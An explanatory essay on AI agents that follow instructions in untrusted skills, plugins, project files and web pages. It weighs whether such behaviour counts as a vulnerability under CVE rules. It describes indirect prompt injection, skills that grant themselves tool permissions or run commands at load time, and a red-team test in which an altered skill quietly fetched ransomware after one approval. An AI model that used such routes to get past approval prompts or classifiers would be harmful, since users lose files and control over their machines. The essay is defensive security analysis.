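# When an AI agent follows instructions from untrusted third-party content: vulnerability, documented feature or misuse

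## How an agent comes to act on a stranger's instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run commands, change files or send messages. People use agents to write software, sort email and handle paperwork. In doing this work, agents read much text that their users did not write, such as add-ons from public catalogues, files in downloaded projects, web pages and incoming messages. Some of that text contains instructions, and agents sometimes carry them out.

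When an agent causes harm by following a stranger's instructions, vendors and security researchers often disagree about whether the product is at fault. A vendor may answer that the agent worked as designed and that the user chose to trust the text. A researcher may report the same behaviour as a vulnerability that the vendor should fix. Others blame whoever wrote the text and see no fault in the product. Choosing between these positions depends on how the stranger's text reaches the model and what controls whether the model's output takes effect on the user's computer.

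### Agents, skills, plugins and MCP servers

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it supplies tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or querying an online service. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context window, the text the model works from at each step. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect malicious skill files, points out that any outside text that steers the agent therefore inherits the privileges of the person running the agent.

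A skill is a folder containing written instructions, in a file named SKILL.md, and often scripts. An agent loads it when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that several dozen products now use the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

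A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a larger package that can hold several skills, connections to other software, and "hooks", which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed moments, such as after every edit. Anthropic tells users that whatever a plugin runs, "it runs as you". Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, says this covers the terminal, local files and environment variables, which are stored values that developers often use for passwords and access keys.

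The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Each application needs one client and each tool needs one program, called an MCP server, instead of the separate software that could otherwise be needed for every pairing of application and tool. The client sends a request to the server and adds the reply to the model's context window. Yang and colleagues describe such a reply as "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM" (large language model). Anyone can write a server. Anthropic reviews servers listed in its directory against its listing criteria, but does not audit their security.

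### What an approval prompt and a sandbox do

An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action happens. The agent program shows the action that the model has requested and waits for a yes or no. A sandbox is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network addresses that a command can reach while it runs. Anthropic's manual makes the same distinction. An agent can have either control without the other. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools touch anything outside the working folder, but a shell command that the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has also turned on the sandbox.

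Permission prompts protect users only to the extent that users pay attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was gathering evidence for a change to its own product. Even so, the gap between the testers and an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, is wide.

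That reviewer is a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It checks actions in place of the user in "auto mode", which is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions. So when a skill leads the model to request a risky command, another model may well be the first to check the request. Some actions skip that check because users can write standing rules that allow particular commands. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for the shell. Auto mode does not apply rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

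### How a skill loads and runs

Suppose someone has written a skill for preparing invoices. Its description reads "Prepares monthly invoices and billing reports", and its body includes the sentence "Run the setup script, then upload the report." *Agent Skills*, the overview in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes what happens, in order, once a user has such a skill.

1. At startup the agent program puts the skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. This takes up about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a user can keep many skills on hand at little cost. The body of the skill stays on the disk.
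2. The user asks for the March invoices. The model compares the request with the descriptions in front of it and picks the invoice skill. The user can also call the skill by name.
3. The full text of SKILL.md enters the context window. In Claude Code it remains there for the rest of the session.
4. The model follows the text. It requests a command that runs the setup script, and later another that uploads the report. The script runs like any other program on the machine, and only its output comes back to the model.

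In the second step, the model chooses a skill based on a description written by the skill's author, and Li and colleagues note that nothing checks that the skill's body matches that description. In the fourth step, the model doesn't have to read the script. If the script prints "setup complete", those two words may be the only information the model receives about it.

When a user installs a skill, the agent follows its instructions with whatever permissions the agent already has, as the security company Snyk explains in its article *From SKILL.md to Shell Access in Three Lines of Markdown*. The user does not grant permissions one by one, as they would for a phone app. Li and colleagues make the same point. The open standard does not require a skill to declare every action it may take, or require products to hold it to the actions it declares, so the skill can use any action open to the agent.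 Individual products can limit those actions. On the Claude API, the service through which developers build on Claude, skills run in a closed container with no network access, so the invoice skill could not send its report to an outside service. In Claude Code, the same skill has the network access of any other program on the computer.

### What a skill can approve or run by itself

The steps above do not change the user's approval settings. Claude Code also has two documented options that let skill authors change what happens at or before an approval check.

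The first option is a line in the file's header called `allowed-tools`. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude can use the tools on that line without asking permission during the turn in which the skill starts. The grant ends when the user sends another message, and starting the skill again renews it. In an earlier version of the manual, online in May 2026, the grant lasted as long as the skill was active. Tools that aren't listed remain available under the user's ordinary settings, despite the line's name. The author of the invoice skill could list the setup script there so that it runs without a prompt, and Anthropic gives instructions for doing this with scripts that come inside a skill. If the skill belongs to a project folder, the grant takes effect only after the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. Anthropic advises reading such skills before accepting,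 "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

Other products may treat the same line differently. The open standard lists the field as "Experimental", with support that may vary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Li and colleagues found that support differs even between Anthropic's own products. Claude Code applies the line, but it has no effect in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents. A user therefore cannot tell from the header alone what the skill will be able to do.

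The second option is a command that runs while the skill is loading. An author can mark a line of SKILL.md so that Claude Code runs the command on it and replaces the line with the output before the model receives the text. The ordinary use is harmless, such as inserting a list of a project's latest changes for the model to summarise. But the model receives only the output, so it has no chance to refuse the command. The `disableSkillShellExecution` setting turns the feature off for skills that come from users, projects and plugins, and an organisation can impose that setting on its staff. A flyingpenguin blog post, *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown Is a Context-Trust Defect*, objects that the setting is off by default, so users have to find it themselves. Load-time commands are a Claude Code feature and do not work in Claude's chat application or through the API.

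### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. A shop's website might let customers search for an order by typing a name, and early programs pasted that name straight into a database command. A customer who typed a fragment of a command instead could change what the database did. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the name to the database separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the name, so nothing the customer types can become part of the command.

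Li and colleagues use this comparison to show what language models lack. The vendor's system prompt, the user's request, the text of a skill and the contents of a web page all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, and the model processes them all the same way. Vendors do insert markers where each part begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page. That training produces a strong tendency, but no software enforces it the way the database enforces its rule about names.

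A vendor cannot simply have the agent ignore every instruction outside the user's own message, because people ask agents to follow the steps in an installation guide or deal with the requests in their inbox. The same sentence, such as "Run the setup script, then upload the report", may be something the user wants done in one case and not in another. The difference depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user meant to authorise, and the model has to infer both from more text.

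In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows their instructions instead of the user's. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside other content, such as a web page or a document.

Defences have made such attacks much less likely to succeed, though Anthropic concedes that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injections, ten times each, on the versions of two coding agents that were current in July 2026. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review switched on and 19.03% with full access. Even without auto mode, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which suggests that most of their resistance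 came from training. But the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so the figures do not show how well the agents would resist attacks tuned to them. Separately, the safety research company Apollo Research built attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and the classifier still missed 7% of these attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

Harmful instructions are even harder to detect in skills. A filter that screens web pages can treat a command addressed to an AI model as a warning sign, because most pages contain none. But a skill consists of such commands, so the filter would have to distinguish the harmful ones from the legitimate ones. In the invoice skill, the harmful instruction may be worded exactly as it would be in a legitimate skill.

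### Three routes and four versions of one sentence

A stranger's instructions can reach an agent through installed, opened or encountered content. Installed content is what the user has added to the agent, such as a skill or a plugin. Opened content is in a project the user has opened with the agent. Encountered content is whatever the agent comes across while working, such as a web page, an email or an MCP server's reply. The sentence in the invoice skill can reach an agent in any of these ways.

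1. The user installs the skill from a public catalogue. The setup script creates a folder and a template, and the report goes to the accounting service that the description names. The skill does what it says.
2. The user installs a skill with the same description and the same sentence, but its setup script also copies saved passwords to a server that the skill's author controls. Reading the script beforehand might not have helped. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by another security company, shows how a harmless script can fetch the newest release of some outside component each time it runs, so that the owner of the component can add hostile code after the user's review.
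3. The user installs nothing. They download somebody else's billing project and start the agent in its folder, where the same SKILL.md lies among the project's files. Claude Code finds skills in the folder where it starts and in the folders above it, up to the top of the project, and it picks up others in subfolders when it reads or edits files there. In an interactive session it also asks, the first time, whether the user trusts the folder.
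4. There is no skill at all. The user asks the agent to find out how a customer wants invoices laid out, and a web page that the agent fetches contains the sentence "Run the setup script, then upload the report." For most fetches Claude Code has a separate model call read the page and passes on only the answer, so the sentence may or may not reach the model that can act on it.

People disagree about which of three labels fits cases like these. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break the product's stated or implied rules about who may do what (its security policy). A documented feature is behaviour that the supplier intends, describes and does not promise to prevent. A misuse risk is the risk that someone will use a feature to cause harm even though the product has no defect.

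## What makes a behaviour a vulnerability

An argument over whether a product has a vulnerability is often about whether the behaviour should receive a CVE ID. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0 of which took effect on 25 August 2026.

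The rules define a vulnerability and then give guidance for hard cases. Capitalised words mark how binding each rule is. A MUST is mandatory, a SHOULD is a recommendation, and a MAY leaves the choice to the CNA. Most of the rules that bear on AI agents are SHOULDs and MAYs, so two CNAs can both follow the rules and still disagree about whether the same behaviour is a vulnerability.

### The four parts of the definition

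A vulnerability first requires "one or more weaknesses in a Product". The weakness need not be a programming error, because the definition also covers "conditions or behaviors". One of the rules' examples is a CVE record for a product that used an unencrypted protocol, which is a design choice. A vendor who shows that an agent worked as designed has therefore not ruled out a vulnerability, since the design may be the weakness.

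Someone must also be able to exploit the weakness. Nobody needs to have done so, and the rules set no minimum success rate. This matters for language models because the same attack can work only on some attempts or with some models. In November 2026, Amazon published a CVE record for Kiro Web, its hosted coding agent. Crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user could lead to commands running in the user's development environment, but only with certain models, five of which the record lists. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

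Exploitation must also cause a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that an outsider can read private data, alter data or run commands, or stop something from working. Behaviour with no security impact SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability (rule 4.1.2). If a web page gets an agent to answer in rhyme, the page's author has manipulated the model but gained no access to anything. Attacks on agents with access to a shell and a user's files usually meet this condition.

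Finally, the weakness must allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An explicit policy is one that the supplier has stated or built into the product. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building agents, requires a person's consent before it runs Python code. In August 2026 Amazon published a CVE record, listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, for a flaw that let a crafted prompt bypass this requirement. Because the requirement was built in, nobody had to work out what users expected. The rules treat physical attacks similarly. Stealing a laptop exposes no vulnerability in it, but bypassing a feature that erases the laptop after several failed logins does (4.1.4).

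An implicit policy is harder to establish. The rules do not define one, and CNAs have to use their own judgement about any "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy or claim" (4.4).

### Why disputes about agents turn on the implicit policy

The honest invoice skill does no harm, so nobody has reason to complain about it. With the password-stealing skill, the downloaded project or the web page, a vendor and a researcher could agree that the agent followed a stranger's text, that an attacker can cause this and that the user loses data. They could still disagree about what the user had authorised.

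The vendor has a good argument that the skill that steals passwords does not reveal a vulnerability in the agent. The user installed the skill, and Anthropic, for example, warns users about what a plugin can do. The user did not want the passwords to leave the computer, but the vendor never promised that the agent would make a skill do only what its description says. Whether the downloaded project reveals a vulnerability depends on what the user accepted by trusting the folder. The web page is the hardest case for the vendor to defend, because the user chose neither the text nor its author, and few people would agree to let any page on the internet control their computer.

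Some CNAs have written their own tests for what counts as a vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, assigns a CVE ID only when an issue "violates the intended security model". It also asks whether the issue affects users who follow documented practices, and an attack that requires the user to ignore warnings may not qualify. The official definition it quotes does not mention a security policy, but the foundation's phrase "intended security model" serves much the same purpose. However, that phrase refers to what the designer intended, whereas an implicit policy can also rest on what users reasonably assume.

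A vendor can argue that documentation should settle whether a behaviour is a vulnerability. If the manual states that a skill runs with the user's permissions, letting an unwritten rule override it would make the manual worthless and turn any harmful use of a permitted action into a product flaw. A researcher can reply that an implicit policy is by definition unwritten, and that if a sentence in the manual could cancel it, a vendor could excuse any flaw by documenting it. The rules on default settings partly support each side.

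### Defaults that surprise users

The CVE Program has been considering for some time how to treat insecure default settings. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, listed as a future topic a vote to let CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign IDs for them. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, from May that year, included one sentence on the subject, which said that insecure default settings SHOULD count as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 keeps this recommendation, but adds that the decision is complicated and may attract more disputes than others, and divides the question into parts.

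| Rule | Force | What it asks of a CNA |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3.1 | MUST | Make reasonable efforts to understand the default settings. The CNA SHOULD consider documentation, general knowledge and common uses. |
| 4.1.3.2 | SHOULD | Treat a default as a vulnerability if it leads to poorly documented, surprising or unexpected security behaviour. |
| 4.1.3.3 | SHOULD | Treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation. |
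| 4.1.3.4 | MAY | Decide that a consistently well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. |
| 4.1.3.5 | SHOULD NOT | Treat a well-documented or commonly understood change from the default as a vulnerability, if an authorised user made it. |

Documentation helps a supplier, but it is not enough on its own. Under rule 4.1.3.4 the documentation has to be consistent, and people have to know about the behaviour. For example, Anthropic documents Claude Code's load-time commands, which run before the model receives a skill's text, and the setting that turns them off. But someone who thinks of a skill as a page of advice may be surprised that loading it can run a command, and that surprise is a reason to apply rule 4.1.3.2. The `allowed-tools` line in a skill's header also raises a question of consistency, because Anthropic has changed its manual's account of how long the grant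 lasts, and not all Anthropic products apply the line.

Rules 4.1.3.3 and 4.1.3.4 can also conflict. If a default is well known, thoroughly documented and directly exploitable, the first rule recommends calling it a vulnerability, the second permits not calling it one, and neither takes precedence.

Rule 4.1.3.5 protects suppliers when authorised users loosen the controls themselves, for example by giving an agent full access or writing a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. The supplier cannot rely on Rule 4.1.3.5 if a hostile web page leads the agent to loosen its own settings, because no authorised user made the change.

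### Imperfect filters, hostile code and changing attitudes

Vendors protect agents partly with detectors, such as the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Under rule 4.1.6, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. So an attack that the classifier wrongly allows would normally not get a CVE ID, but a programming error that made the agent skip the classifier could.

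This rule covers only the ability to bypass an imperfect defence. The system behind the defence may still be vulnerable, for instance because text from any web page can lead to a shell command with no enforced check in between. Training a model to resist prompt injection is also an imperfect defence, but the rule alone therefore doesn't let a supplier conclude that no successful injection counts as a vulnerability. The previous version of the rule gave one example of an exception, a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and then fails to. The new version omits that example, although breaking a stated claim can still amount to breaking an explicit policy.

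Under Rule 4.1.7, one of the few absolute rules, general-purpose code written to do harm MUST NOT count as a vulnerability. The password-stealing invoice skill would get no CVE ID of its own, just as a computer virus gets none. A CNA would have to judge separately whether the agent that ran the skill has a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.8 covers products that somebody has modified to be malicious, such as a legitimate program with a back door added by an intruder. A CNA MAY treat these as vulnerabilities. A legitimate skill could fall under this rule if an intruder took over its author's account and made the skill malicious.

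Under rule 4.1.13, a CNA MAY recognise a new vulnerability, or a new type of vulnerability, solely because expectations have changed. The rules' examples are encryption methods that became insecure as computers grew faster, and unencrypted protocols that people once accepted. CNAs could likewise come to recognise a vulnerability in agents that follow instructions in project files. If a consensus forms around such a "Vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE Program MUST consider updating its rules (4.4.4).

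Two further rules limit a CNA's grounds for refusing an ID. The type of technology MUST NOT be the sole basis for deciding whether to assign one, and the rule lists artificial intelligence as an example (4.2.3). A supplier therefore cannot reject a report merely because it involves a language model, though odd behaviour by a model does not by itself entitle a researcher to an ID. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it SHOULD assign an ID so that people can refer to the issue while they discuss it (4.4.3). The second rule helps a researcher only when the CNA is in doubt, which a supplier confident in its design will not be.

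### A precedent without AI: Office macros

Word and Excel documents can contain macros, small programs that automate work. Microsoft intended and documented them, and many businesses depend on them. Attackers have been sending people documents with hostile macros since the 1990s. For years, Office opened such documents with macros switched off and showed a button to switch them on, so the attacker had to persuade the recipient to click it.

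In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It briefly withdrew the change in July, then restored it. Office still supported macros, but files from the internet no longer showed a button to enable them, and a user who wanted them had to unblock the file in its properties.

Under today's rules, the old behaviour was probably not a vulnerability. The hostile macro was malicious code, which rule 4.1.7 excludes. The feature was well documented and widely known, so rule 4.1.3.4 would have let a CNA decline to treat it as a vulnerability. An authorised user made the change by clicking the button, and the meaning of that click was commonly understood, at least among people with security training. The best argument that it was a vulnerability is rule 4.1.13, which is optional (a MAY), because attitudes to running code from an emailed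 document had plainly changed by 2022.

The new default also does not prove that the old one was a vulnerability. When a supplier changes a default "to address a Vulnerability", other CNAs SHOULD agree that there was one (4.1.3.6), but Microsoft presented its change as protection against the abuse of a feature. Once the block existed, however, Microsoft treated ways around it as vulnerabilities. Office recognises files from the internet by a mark that Windows attaches to them, and in November 2022 Microsoft published CVE IDs for flaws that let files evade the mark. A hostile macro could do the same damage before and after 2022, but Microsoft now had a boundary that an attacker could break.

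The comparison with Office partly favours agent vendors, because it shows that a dangerous feature can remain a documented feature for decades and that its supplier can restrict it without conceding a flaw. But older versions of Office asked the user to click a button for each document. An agent in auto mode can read a web page and act on it without a comparable click, so its vendor has a weaker claim that the user authorised the result.

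### Faulty prompts and misplaced trust

A CVE record identifies one flaw in one or more products. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes the types of weakness behind such flaws. Its entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse that data with the developer's instructions. The CWE team files it under command injection, which is related to SQL injection, the database attack that parameterised queries prevent.

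According to a note in the entry, which CIRCL also reproduces, analysts should use the entry only if the fault lies in how the product neutralises input while it generates a prompt. According to the same note, a different entry might fit if the product built its prompt from "third-party sources that should not have been trusted", as may happen in indirect prompt injection.

If an agent program pastes a web page into the prompt and the page can imitate the marker that opens the user's turn, the developers built the prompt badly and can fix the code. When the program correctly labels the page as outside content but the model still follows the page's instructions, the prompt is not at fault. Any weakness lies in letting text from that source influence actions at all, which is a decision about whom the product trusts. Vendors are much more likely to defend that decision as a documented feature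 than to defend a marker that a page can imitate.

The distinction is less clear than the note implies because, according to the same entry, a model often has no way to identify malicious language in a prompt. The note also does not name the entry to use for misplaced trust.

CNAs apply the CWE-1427 label loosely. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page listed 32 vulnerabilities under it in early December 2026. One of them, published by IBM, concerns a library call in the IBM i operating system, and its description is unrelated to language models. Others fit well, such as a flaw in the code-hosting service GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often CNAs accept prompt injection as a vulnerability, though the GitLab and Amazon records show that they sometimes do.

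### Who decides

Each CNA publishes a scope that describes the vulnerabilities it covers, usually those in its own products if it is a software company. The CNA with the most appropriate scope MUST get the first opportunity to assign an ID, which the programme calls the right of first refusal. In many cases that CNA is the supplier. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast We Speak CVE, described this right as a new fundamental concept in the 2024 rules.

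The process after a refusal depends on whether the issue is already public. If it is, the supplier gives up the decision if it announces in advance that it will not assign an ID, or if it refuses or fails to respond within 72 hours. A Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, MUST then determine whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it MUST direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal. The other CNA may be a CNA of last resort, which handles cases outside other CNAs' scope.

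If the issue is not yet public and the supplier sees no vulnerability, the reporter MUST go through the programme's dispute procedure. If the supplier accepts that there is a vulnerability but declines to assign an ID, a reporter that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope MAY assign one. These rules give a frustrated researcher some reason to publish, because one who has already published gets a decision from a Root without having to open a dispute.

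People also disagree about when the 72 hours begin. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which a vendor disputed that a reported issue was a vulnerability. A second CNA agreed with the researcher and took the case to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the top-level Root concerned. The second CNA eventually published the record. According to the minutes, which name neither CNA, the 72 hours should start only when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the issue is first reported. This is hard to reconcile with the written rule, because one of its triggers is a failure to respond within 72 hours. Board members broadly agreed that clearer documentation would help, but the August 2026 version of the rule has the same three triggers in the same words.

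Either side of a dispute can contest a determination, and the CVE record may then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed records that stay disputed permanently. Some members wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final determination. Others preferred to leave both views on the record and let each organisation decide how to respond. The second approach has some appeal for agents, because a behaviour may matter to a company whose agent browses the open web but hardly affect one whose agent reads only the company's own files.

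### Suppliers as the first judges of their own agents

All three of the best-known American developers of AI models are CNAs. Google has been one since the 2010s, originally for products such as Chrome and Android. OpenAI (2025) described itself as a CNA for its own products and services in a policy dated 20 November 2025, but did not say when it became one. Anthropic joined on 28 July 2026, according to the trade-press article *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). It covers the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, so Anthropic now makes the first decision on whether a flaw reported in Claude Code gets a CVE ID.

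This arrangement is reasonable because the supplier knows the design, can reproduce the problem and has to write the fix. Suppliers do assign IDs against their own agents, as Amazon did for Kiro Web and Strands, but in both cases Amazon could repair the fault without giving up a feature that customers wanted. The arrangement is harder to rely on when the reported behaviour is the feature, because the supplier then has to decide what its product implicitly promised. If it interprets that promise broadly, it ends up with a public record of a flaw and may have to redesign the product.

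The rules contain some checks besides the Root and the dispute procedure. If a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs SHOULD agree (4.1.1), but there is no matching rule for when the supplier finds none. A supplier that accepts requests only under terms that restrict disclosure loses its right of first refusal (3.2.4.2, new in version 4.2.0). A CNA's own disclosure policy MUST NOT prevent it from following the programme's rules (3.2.6.4).

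A supplier can still settle much in advance, as OpenAI does in its policy. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", in which OpenAI includes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. It also rules out CVE IDs for misconfigurations and for fixes that only add another layer of defence. It does not list third-party prompt injection among the exclusions. OpenAI could class it as model behaviour, which would put it outside the policy, or as a way to run commands on a user's machine, which looks like an ordinary security flaw in software that OpenAI distributes. If OpenAI chose the first reading and the issue was public, a Root would still have to make its own determination, because a refusal announced in advance is one of the three triggers.

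Suppliers also differ over whether to assign CVE IDs to flaws in hosted services. OpenAI will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". Amazon assigned one for Kiro Web, although it had already fixed the hosted service and customers did not need to act. The CVE Board (2024) noted in December 2024 that Google had announced "No Action CVEs", modelled on a similar initiative at Microsoft. Under the rules, a CNA SHOULD assign an ID if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act on it or assess the risk (4.2.2.2). A supplier can use this rule to defend leaving out minor server-side flaws, but would find it harder to defend leaving out a serious one. The absence of a CVE ID for a hosted agent may therefore reflect the supplier's policy more than the agent's safety.

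AI companies cannot easily assign CVE IDs to flaws in a rival's agent. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Participants must not assign IDs for the products of a supplier that is a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, they can assign an ID after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. A participant could therefore report a flaw in a competitor's agent, but a competitor that is a CNA would make the first decision on whether to assign an ID.

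### The playbook for AI vulnerabilities

The CVE Program has been trying to give CNAs more specific guidance. It has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. That December, a Board member warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might set the scope of CVE for AI. The working group then asked its members which of a set of cases they would give a CVE ID. The CVE Board (2025) heard in January 2025 that the answers were "surprisingly mixed". Vendors and researchers are unlikely to agree on such cases if the specialists who volunteered to write the guidance could not.

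The group expected to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" in May 2025, later gave 7 July as the date for a draft, and presented one to the CVE Board on 1 October. The draft is for organisations that release products containing AI and covers when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVE IDs. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

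Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Around 1.57% concerned AI. Two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software used to build or run AI systems, and the remaining third, about 0.52% of all records, involved attacks on the AI itself. These shares depend on an automated classifier and count only what CNAs agreed to record, so they would exclude a behaviour that every supplier regards as a documented feature.

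The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026. Its public forum on AI in July dealt mainly with the many bugs that AI tools now find in ordinary software, and according to the CVE Program (2026) the discussion reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme. The August rules list other documents that a CNA may need to consult, but not the playbook.

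## Installed skills: is running their commands a documented feature?

Researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, altered one of Anthropic's own skills so that it ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them. Anthropic answered in late 2025 that skills exist to run code and that users should install only those they trust. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has since written a detailed security policy based on similar reasoning.

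### The ransomware test

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes how Cato's team modified GIF Creator, an open-source skill from Anthropic that makes short animations. They added one function, whose name suggested that it tidied up each animation after saving it, but it downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. The function used the same software libraries as many legitimate tools and suppressed error messages that might have revealed it. The change took little expertise. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware*, Cherny asked Claude Code itself where in the skill to put the addition.

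Cherny writes that even in Claude's strictest approval mode, the user saw and approved only the skill's main script. Neither the user nor the model could have read the downloaded script before approval, because it was not in the skill's folder and reached the computer only after the main script had started. When the team had the function fetch MedusaLocker, a real strain of ransomware, the malware encrypted the test machine's files without another prompt or warning.

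Cato ran the test in a controlled environment, and no outside user or company lost any files. The test is convincing evidence that the mechanism works, because the function did only what scripts ordinarily do. But it doesn't show how many people would install such a skill or notice the addition. A programmer who read the function could have seen that it fetched and ran outside code, though not what that code would do. Cherny's warning of multimillion-dollar damage rests on an industry average for ransomware incidents, and Cato sells security services to the companies she was warning.

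Cato's attack also needed no prompt injection, because an ordinary program that the user had approved did the damage.

### One approval and everything after it

Cato reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that it had designed skills to execute code. It said Claude asks users before running a skill and warns them that "Claude may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill." It added, "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." Anthropic later gave Axios the same answer.

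Cherny accepts that skills have to run code but objects that a single approval covers too much. Once the user approves, the skill's code can read and change files, download more code and contact other computers without asking again. She calls this a "consent gap", because users approve the part they can see while other operations run under the same approval.

The gap arises because Claude Code can prompt the user for permission only when the model requests an action, and a running script acts without the model. To prompt for each later download, Claude Code would need to monitor or confine the script, such as with a sandbox. Cherny recommends running Claude's code in a sandbox or a virtual machine, and using only skills from trusted sources. The second recommendation is close to what Anthropic told her.

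Anthropic and Cato therefore agree about what happened on the test machine. They disagree about what the user authorised by saying yes.

### The argument for calling it a feature

Anthropic's reply contains most of an argument that can defend any agent that runs installed code. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Running code is part of the purpose of a skill.
2. The supplier documents this.
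3. The user chose to install the skill.
4. The skill crossed no security boundary, meaning a point where software enforces the rules about who may do what.

The supplier concludes that the agent has no vulnerability. This matches how people think about other software. If someone installs a malicious program and it deletes their photographs, they blame its author, and perhaps themselves for installing it, but they do not usually report a flaw in the operating system.

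Each premise is at least partly true of Cato's test. Critics have to show that it is not true enough to support the conclusion.

### Purpose and scope

Skills in general exist partly to run code, but the GIF Creator skill exists to make animations. That requires reading some images and writing a file, not encrypting the user's other documents. A critic can say that Anthropic has treated the purpose of the skill format as the purpose of every skill.

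A supplier can reply that somebody would have to specify what each skill needs in order to hold it to its purpose, and the open standard does not require this. A simple rule, such as treating every download as outside a skill's purpose, would not work either, because many legitimate skills download components from the internet.

Anthropic does limit skills more tightly on the Claude API, where they run in a container without network access, so Cato's function could not have fetched its script there. The same limit in Claude Code would stop much of the harm, but it would also stop programmers from using the agent for ordinary tasks such as installing a software package. The objection about scope therefore supports narrower permissions, but it does not show that Anthropic had promised them to Claude Code's users. Without such a promise, stated or implied, there is no policy for the skill to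 violate.

### Documentation and what users expect

The warning that Anthropic quoted to Cato mentions "code, or files from this Skill". The skill's code downloaded the ransomware from a server that the warning did not mention. A user could read the warning carefully and still believe that reviewing the skill's folder would reveal everything that was going to run.

Cherny argues that the prompts make this worse by creating "a false sense of safety". Someone who approves a script they have been shown may think they are approving only that script. If that belief is common and reasonable, the CVE rule on surprising default behaviour gives a CNA a reason to recognise a vulnerability even though the supplier has documented the feature.

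Anthropic's best answer is that scripts have always worked this way. Installers routinely download further files, and a developer who approves one does not expect a list of everything it will fetch. Anthropic also tells users elsewhere that a plugin runs with the user's own permissions, which include downloading files.

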